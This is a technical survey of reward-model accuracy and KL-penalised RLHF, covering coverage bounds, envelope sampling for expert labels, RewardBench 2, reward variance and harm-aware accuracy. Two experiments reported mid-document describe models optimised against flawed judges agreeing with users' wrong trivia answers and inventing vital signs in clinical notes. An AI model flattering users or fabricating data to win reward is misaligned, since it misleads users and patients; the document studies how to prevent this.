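In reinforcement learning with a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight λ, the best policy for a reward r has a simple form:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the penalised objective gives, for any policy μ,

V(μ) − λ KL(μ ‖ π_ref) = λ log Z − λ KL(μ ‖ π_r).

The divergence on the right is zero only when μ = π_r, so π_r is the unique best policy. Any other policy μ has an objective value lower by λ KL(μ ‖ π_r).

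The policy's odds between two responses are their reference odds times e^(reward gap/λ), so the policy depends on the size of every reward gap. Suppose the reference policy returns three responses equally often, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and λ = 1. The table shows what happens when the fitted reward has the right order but the wrong scale. The developer trains the policy on the fitted reward, and the last two columns are calculated from the true reward.

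| Policy | Chance of each response | Average true reward | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Rewards × 0.1 | 30%, 33%, 37% | 1.07 | 1.063 |
| True rewards | 9%, 24%, 67% | 1.58 | 1.309 |
| Rewards × 3 | 0.2%, 5%, 95% | 1.95 | 1.056 |

All three reward functions have perfect order accuracy and identical label accuracy. Tripling the rewards raises the average true reward, but the policy moves so far from the reference policy that it loses most of the gain in the penalised objective. A developer who cares only about true reward might prefer the tripled version here, but the penalty is also meant to limit the damage from reward errors, and tripling the rewards weakens it by a factor of 3.

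*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if the fitted reward ranks all responses correctly, its optimal policy under the penalty has a higher average true reward than the reference policy, unless all responses are equally good. This is because the density ratio e^(r̂/λ)/Z then rises with the true reward. The result does not give the size of the improvement, and it applies only when every pair is in the right order.

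### How reward errors change the penalised objective

Accurate gaps give a stronger guarantee. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which responses experts should score when a developer has a cheap but flawed reward, such as an AI judge. The developer buys expert scores for n responses and uses them to correct the judge before optimising against it.

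Let r̂ be the corrected reward and r the true one. Mix them as r_t = (1 − t)r̂ + t·r, and let π_t be the optimal policy for r_t, so that t runs from the developer's policy at 0 to the ideal policy at 1. The second derivative of log Z along this path is the variance of r̂ − r under π_t, divided by λ². Taylor's theorem then gives an exact formula for the shortfall in the penalised objective:

shortfall = (1/λ) ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_{π_t}(r̂ − r) dt.

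Let ρ be the distribution of the responses that the experts score, and let K be the largest value of π_t(y)/ρ(y) over all responses and all t. Each variance under π_t is at most K times the variance under ρ, so

shortfall ≤ K/(2λ) × Var_ρ(r̂ − r) = K/(4λ) × squared gap error,

with the squared gap error measured on independent pairs from ρ. In the example with tripled rewards and equal reference probabilities, the bound is 3.8 and the actual shortfall is 0.25. Much of the slack comes from K, which applies the worst density ratio to every response.

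This bound depends on the squared error, whereas the earlier bound on expected reward depends on its square root. Halving every gap error therefore cuts this bound to a quarter, if K stays the same. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) found a corresponding reduction in the data needed. When the reference policy covers the responses well enough and the target shortfall is small, the required number of samples grows as the inverse of the shortfall rather than as its inverse square.

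The coverage factor K can still be very large. If ρ is the reference policy and rewards span a range R, K can approach e^(R/λ), which is about 22,000 for R = 1 and λ = 0.1. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses a weaker condition that requires coverage only for policies within a fixed divergence of the reference policy. This helps, but density ratios can be large even when the divergence is small. For example, a policy within 1 nat of the reference policy can raise a response's probability from 0.1% to 22%. A rare response whose reward is overestimated can therefore remain a problem even with a divergence penalty.

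### Choosing which responses to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues reduce the coverage factor by changing which responses the experts score. They start with a set of plausible rewards near the judge's reward, each of which has an optimal policy. For each response, they take the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. Scaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives the envelope distribution. A theorem by Yuri Shtarkov implies that no other distribution has a smaller worst-case coverage factor over the set.

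If a plausible reward can raise one response by at most σ relative to the others, a response with probability s under the judge's optimal policy can reach at most

s / (s + (1 − s)e^(−σ/λ)).

With σ = 1 and λ = 0.25, a response with a probability of 1% could reach 35.5%, and one with a probability of 50% could reach 98.2%. The envelope therefore multiplies the rarer response's share by a factor about 18 times as large as the other's. A developer can sample from the envelope by drawing responses from the policy optimised against the judge and accepting the less likely ones more often.

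Dandapanthula and colleagues illustrate the benefit with one good response and K bad ones that the judge overrates (K is now the number of bad responses). The bad responses have a total probability of ε under the reference policy, and each label corrects only the response it applies to. Labelling all the bad responses takes on the order of K log K draws from the envelope, but (K/ε) log K from the reference policy. With 100 bad responses and ε = 1%, about 1,540 envelope draws are enough to label them all with 95% probability, provided the penalty is weak enough. After 7,100 draws from the reference policy, there is a 95% probability that at least 12 bad responses remain unlabelled. If the judge scores each of those 12 responses 1 higher than the good response and λ is 0.1, they make up about 96% of the final policy's responses.

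In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer. The model could return only the correct answer or the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. When the judge was corrected with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%. With 256 labels from the envelope instead, it was 2.1%.

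In another experiment, a model wrote clinical notes and the judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs. The researchers used eight scored notes to revise the judge's instructions. When those notes came from the original model, 19.8% of the final model's notes contained at least three invented vital signs, and average quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they came from the envelope, only 1.0% of the final model's notes contained that many, and average quality was 0.658. The envelope mostly prevented harm, since quality hardly rose above its starting point. The reference scores came from another language model instead of physicians.

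The theory also assumes that the chosen set of plausible rewards contains both the true reward and the corrected reward, and a developer usually cannot check this. If the set does not contain the true reward, the envelope may still give too little weight to the responses that matter.

The table summarises which error and which kind of coverage matter for each goal.

| Goal | Error that must be small | Coverage condition |
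|---|---|---|
| Predict a policy's expected reward | Squared reward error under the reference policy | That policy has a moderate χ² |
| High expected reward from best-of-N, at the optimal rate | Squared reward error under the reference policy | A good policy has a moderate maximum density ratio, and N is well chosen |
| High expected reward from sampling with a χ² penalty | Squared reward error under the reference policy | A good policy has a moderate χ² |
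| High win rate from best-of-N | Ordering error under the reference policy | A good policy has little excess mass at a moderate M, and N is well chosen |
| High penalised objective | Squared gap error on the labelled distribution | The labels cover the optimal policies for the fitted reward, the true reward and every mixture of the two |
| Some improvement in expected reward under the penalty | Ordering error, which must be exactly zero | The reference policy can produce every response |

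## Whether measured accuracy predicts the trained model's quality

Developers often have little more than accuracy scores to help them choose between reward models. In published tests, these scores predict the results of best-of-N sampling fairly well but the results of reinforcement learning poorly, although reinforcement learning does tend to give worse results with the lowest-scoring reward models.

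Doubts about accuracy go back at least to 2024. That year, Wen and colleagues ran their experiment with flipped labels, and Yanjun Chen and colleagues reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that more accurate reward models do not always produce better language models. Later work has tried to explain why.

### One benchmark, two uses

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people asked chatbots. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones. A reward model is right only if it gives the good response the highest reward, so random guessing scores 25%.

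If a reward model ranks the good response above any one bad response 90% of the time, it will pick the good response over three bad ones 70% to 90% of the time, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same prompts. On RewardBench 2, leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the best reached 84.1%.

To test best-of-N, Malik and colleagues had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average performance of its selected responses was 0.87. A strong correlation makes sense, because both tasks require ranking the best of a few responses first, and theory guarantees a high win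 rate when the ordering error is small and N is well chosen. But the 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, and a correlation over such a wide range is less informative about the choice between two good ones.

The same researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They averaged the results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained directly on the same preference data, without a reward model, scored 60.3. Policies trained against the weakest reward models did worse than the others, but reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the directly trained version.

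Malik and colleagues note that an earlier study also found this levelling off, but they do not isolate its cause. The divergence penalty may contribute, since it limits how much differences between reward models can affect the policy. Their choice to report the best checkpoint from several training settings may also contribute, because it hides any decline late in training and so narrows the reported differences between policies.

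Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced much worse policies. These reward models came from a different line of models than the policy, for example a reward model built on Llama Instruct and used to train a Tulu policy. Weakening the divergence penalty did not close the gap. Results also fell when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Poor coverage, or low connectivity between the training pairs and the policy's responses, could explain both effects. Measuring each reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses could test this. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

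### How a perfectly accurate reward model can train slowly

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO sample responses from the policy and make each one more or less likely depending on how its fitted reward compares with the average. If all the responses have nearly the same fitted reward, the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues measure how much the rewards differ by the reward variance, the variance of the fitted reward over the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the mean squared gap in fitted reward between two independent responses. Accuracy depends only on the signs of these gaps, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and a reward variance arbitrarily close to zero.

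The link to training speed is easiest to see for a policy with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. The slope of the average fitted reward V̂ with respect to the logit of y is

π(y) × (r̂(y) − V̂).

The sum of the squares of these slopes is at most the reward variance, because π(y)² is never larger than π(y). The gradient's length is therefore at most the square root of that variance. The divergence penalty adds nothing to the gradient at the start of training, because the divergence is then at its minimum and has zero slope.

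Suppose a policy returns two responses equally often, there is no penalty, and the better response has a fitted reward higher by g. With very small steps, raising its probability to 90% takes a training time of 6.6/g, where training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The training time is 6.6 for a gap of 1 and 664 for a gap of 0.01, although the reward model ranks the responses correctly in both cases. Multiplying the rewards by 100 would reduce the longer time to 6.6. Rescaling would not help a reward model that already uses its whole permitted range but gives nearly equal rewards to the common responses because most of the range is taken up by responses the policy rarely gives.

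A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it does not, because the higher derivatives are small as well. Their Theorem 1 applies to neural language models and to any reward, true or fitted. The time until its average rises by a chosen amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

The constant depends on the chosen amount, the penalty weight, the maximum response length and the network. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

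Theorem 2 applies to policies with one logit per response. For any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. Training with some almost completely inaccurate model achieves the same increase in time at most of order 1/π(y), where y is some sufficiently good response and π(y) is its starting probability. The inaccurate model gives y a high reward and misranks nearly all pairs that don't include y. Among M responses, only 2/M of the pairs include y, so with 1,000 responses this model's accuracy is at most 0.2%.

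Even the "fast" training time of 1/π(y) can be impractically long, since a particular response of several hundred words can have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. Real networks learn faster than this because raising the probability of one response also raises that of similar ones, an effect the theorem leaves out. The theorem shows that accuracy cannot guarantee fast training, but it doesn't show that inaccurate reward models are a practical choice. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

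### The reward-variance experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained three reward models on mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and the policy's own pairs, in addition to the two described earlier, which were each trained on only one of these sources. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's rewards without changing their order, and put all the rewards on a common scale.

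| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

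These numbers come from only six reward models. Only one ordering of the six by outcome fits the published rank correlations, with the 50% model first and the compressed ArmoRM fifth, ahead of the 0% model. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so both have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, and only the compressed model separates them. The experiment confirms that perfect accuracy is not enough, but it gives little reason to distrust accuracy on the policy's own responses when comparing ordinary reward models.

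Training on ArmoRM itself also started slowly, and for the first couple of passes one of the ordinary reward models raised the true reward faster. With longer training, the gains from the ordinary models levelled off sooner than those from ArmoRM, and the true reward sometimes fell. More accurate reward models tended to reach a given true reward with less divergence from the starting policy.

High reward variance does not ensure a good trained model either. In a further experiment with four public reward models and several language models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in fitted reward. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model differed between language models, as Razin and colleagues' Theorem 3 predicts, because the variance depends on which responses the policy gives.

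### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues ask which individual reward errors slow a policy's improvement. Their theory assumes one prompt, exact gradients and no divergence penalty. In the simplest case, each response again has its own logit, which changes at a rate equal to the slope given above, π(y) × (r̂(y) − V̂). The logit rises when the response's fitted reward is above the policy's current average. For a given distance from that average, the logits of more probable responses change faster.

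The familiar harmful error is a high fitted reward for a bad response. If it exceeds the fitted reward of the best response, training can converge to the bad one. An error is usually benign if the response's fitted reward stays below the policy's starting average, because the response loses probability anyway, unless it is actually the best response. An error can also be beneficial if it lowers the fitted reward of a mediocre response that would otherwise gain much of the policy's probability.

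One of Shang and colleagues' simulations illustrates the beneficial case. The policy starts with a 5% chance of the best response, which has a true reward of 1, and a 50% chance of a mediocre one with a true reward of 0.8. Each of three bad responses has a 15% chance and a reward of −1. The average reward is 0, so the mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the best response's rises at only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The policy soon returns the mediocre response almost every time, and the gradient then nearly vanishes.

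If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the average falls to −0.9, the best response's logit rises at 0.095, and every other logit falls. The policy then moves directly to the best response. Yet the faulty reward model ties three pairs that have a clear winner, so its order accuracy is 70%, compared with 100% for the true reward.

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that a mediocre response can delay training by an arbitrarily long time if the best response's starting probability, p, is small enough. Training on the true reward takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), while training on the faulty reward takes at most on the order of 1/p. But ignoring constants, the ratio between these bounds rises only tenfold when p falls by a factor of 10¹³. Moving towards the mediocre response need not block progress if it shares features with the best one.

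The same trap appeared with rule-based rewards. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts that each carried two formatting constraints, such as starting with a verb. In some runs the model got partial credit, 0.5 for each constraint met, and in others it got an all-or-nothing reward of 1 for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could leave the model meeting only the easy one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest. For some other pairs of constraints, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing failed, so a beneficial error is hard to design.

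### Rare responses in a training run of limited length

The earlier examples in which one rare, overrated response ruined the result assumed that a developer either picks the response with the highest fitted reward or reaches the optimal policy exactly. Shang and colleagues' Proposition 2 partly addresses this problem for policies trained for a limited time.

Suppose the fitted and true rewards differ only on a set Z of responses, by at most Δ. Train one policy on each reward from the same starting point. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector, which is 1 when each response has its own logit. The two policies stay within a total variation distance of ε up to time T, meaning that no set of responses differs in probability by more than ε, provided that

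starting probability of Z ≤ 2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T)).

The proof shows that the probability of Z can grow only slowly while it is small, and that responses in Z affect the gradient only in proportion to their probability. Both results hold even with exact gradients, where every response contributes, so they don't depend on rare responses going unsampled.

The exponential makes the condition extremely strict. The table takes Δ = 1, B = 1 and ε = 5%.

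| Training time T | Largest allowed starting probability of Z |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 1.9 × 10⁻²³ |
| 6.6 | about 10⁻³⁰ |

Each extra unit of time divides the allowed probability by about 22,000. The last row is the time that the two-response policy needed to go from 50% to 90% with a gap of 1. A single long response may well be rarer than 10⁻³⁰, but Z contains every response with a wrong reward, and their total probability must be that small. If the reward model overrates a whole kind of answer that the policy gives one time in a thousand, the proposition guarantees nothing over a useful length of training.

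The effect can be much milder than the condition suggests. Suppose the policy returns an ordinary response 99.9% of the time and an overrated one 0.1% of the time, with a fitted gap of 1, separate logits and no penalty. After a training time of 6.6, the overrated response's probability has risen only to about 0.101%, but it keeps rising and reaches 50% at a time of about 506. With a penalty of weight 0.1, the optimal policy would still return the overrated response about 96% of the time. Limiting training therefore delays the harm but doesn't remove its cause. Best-of-N has no such delay, because with N = 1,000 the overrated response is among the draws 63% of the time.

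Real networks also don't have a separate logit for each response, so a rare response can become more likely along with common, well-rewarded ones that share its features. Its reward error begins to matter once it is common. In Shang and colleagues' runs, each policy produced about 78,000 responses during training. A kind of answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about 78 times even if it never became more common, and each appearance could also make similar answers more likely.

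### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their theory to define a new score, harm-aware accuracy. It doesn't count a misranked pair as an error if the fitted reward of the rejected response is below the policy's average on that prompt. They estimate this average from ten sampled responses. The score therefore depends on the policy and is never lower than plain accuracy.

One study trained four language models with each of its 13 reward models, repeating each combination three times. It used RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm that compares each sampled response with the others for the same prompt. Its published results give the following rank correlations between each score and the rise in true reward.

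| Language model | Plain accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Plain accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The first two columns of scores use UltraFeedback prompts from the policy's own training set. The last column uses the benchmark's prompts, relabelled by ArmoRM, and excludes questions with several correct answers.

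Harm-aware accuracy helped with the two Llama models and made almost no difference with the others. For Qwen3 the two scores are nearly identical. Its untrained responses earn such low rewards that hardly any test response falls below the policy's average, so harm-aware accuracy disregards almost no errors. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must be about 0.56 in absolute value to differ from zero at the 5% level, and none of the correlations on UltraFeedback reaches that. On a second set of prompts, from WildChat, the correlation for the smaller Llama model was negative under both scores.

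The correlation of −0.9 for OLMo is large enough to matter. On that model, the benchmark ranked the reward models in nearly the reverse order of their training results. The high correlation that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-N therefore does not hold for this kind of training, at least when the outcome is measured with a stand-in reward.

A developer may care more about which reward model to choose than about the correlation. The next table shows how much of the largest available gain in true reward they would miss by choosing the reward model with the highest score.

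| Language model | Missed with plain accuracy | Missed with harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% | 3% |

The improvement comes from one reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B. It was the best teacher for both Llama models, and it ranked above the most accurate reward model when some errors were not counted. It also ranked above that model for OLMo, where it was a poor choice of teacher.

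No score that does not take the policy into account could have predicted all these results. The reward model internlm2-1_8b, which had 82.8% accuracy and did so much harm to the smaller Llama model, also lowered the true reward of Qwen3 by 0.969 and was the worst choice for the larger Llama model, yet it was the best of the 13 for OLMo. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the failures either. It ranked this reward model in the middle for both models that the reward model damaged.

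Differences among the remaining reward models were often small. On Qwen3, ten of the 13 raised the true reward by 2.18 to 2.26. This resembles the levelling off in the PPO experiments and makes any ranking of the reward models sensitive to chance.

Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by how likely the policy was to produce its responses, since Proposition 2 suggests that errors on improbable responses matter less. The weighting did not help consistently. This is a weak test of the idea because they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each response, which removes most of the enormous differences in probability between whole responses.

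Harm-aware accuracy can also be misleading, because a reward model that scored every test response below the policy's average would get 100%, however it ranked them. Shang and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation may need more than adjustments to accuracy, because rankings give only coarse information about the true reward and benchmarks often lack the relevant prompts and responses.

### Accuracy as the policy moves

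All these scores describe a reward model before policy training starts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) tracks accuracy during training in a toy problem. A "response" is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The reward model was trained on pairs from the starting policy, then tested on pairs from the current one. Its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, while the true reward rose and then declined.

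More labels from the starting policy would not solve this. A network that small cannot fit the whole surface, so the best fit depends on where the comparisons lie. The same happens when no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences.

Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels but weight each pair by

[π(y) × π(y′)] / [π_ref(y) × π_ref(y′)],

where π is the current policy and π_ref the starting one. The weighted log-loss has the same expected value as the ordinary log-loss on pairs drawn from the current policy. In the toy problem, retraining the reward model this way after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds. Standard training stalled.

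They then applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with an eight-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. With Pythia 1B as the language model and three random seeds, ordinary PPO won 62.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries. Retraining the reward model twice raised this to 73.6%. They reported win rates and true rewards for these experiments but not accuracy, so the fall in accuracy was measured only in the toy problem.

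The weights probably did not cause the improvement. Raw weights vary enormously for long responses, so the researchers capped them at 10 and raised them to the power 0.001. The resulting weights cannot exceed 1.0023, and even a pair that has become e⁵⁰ times less likely has a weight of about 0.95. The retrained reward model therefore learns from almost the same distribution as before.

Much of the gain comes from another change: after each retraining, the penalty measures divergence from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a comparison with one run per method, PPO won 59.6%, PPO with only this change won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The last 4.2 points may come partly from simply replacing the reward model, since a newly trained one makes somewhat different mistakes. They may also be partly chance, because results varied by two or three points between seeds.

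### Log-loss and calibration as predictors

Malik, Razin, Shang and their colleagues compare accuracy, variants of accuracy and reward variance. Their experiments don't show whether held-out log-loss or calibration error would better predict the trained policy's quality.

The closest test of whether accurate reward gaps matter is "Ties", a part of RewardBench 2 with 102 prompts that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. The Ties score therefore depends on the sizes of gaps as well as the order of answers. It correlated less with best-of-16 results than scores in most other areas did, but best-of-N uses only the order, so its results are weak evidence about the value of accurate gaps.

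Log-loss would catch some faults that accuracy misses, such as compressed gaps between rewards, but it would also penalise faults that do not matter in these experiments. Shang and colleagues subtract the mean from the rewards in each training batch and divide by the standard deviation, so tripling every reward changes the log-loss but does not affect the policy. A fair comparison would require rescaling each model's rewards on held-out data, then measuring its log-loss on pairs from the policy being trained.

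A reward model with zero excess log-loss is not necessarily the one that improves a policy fastest. Its reward gaps equal the true gaps on the tested pairs, so training proceeds as it would on the true reward as long as the policy keeps to responses like those tested. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training on the true reward was slower at first than training on a less accurate reward model.
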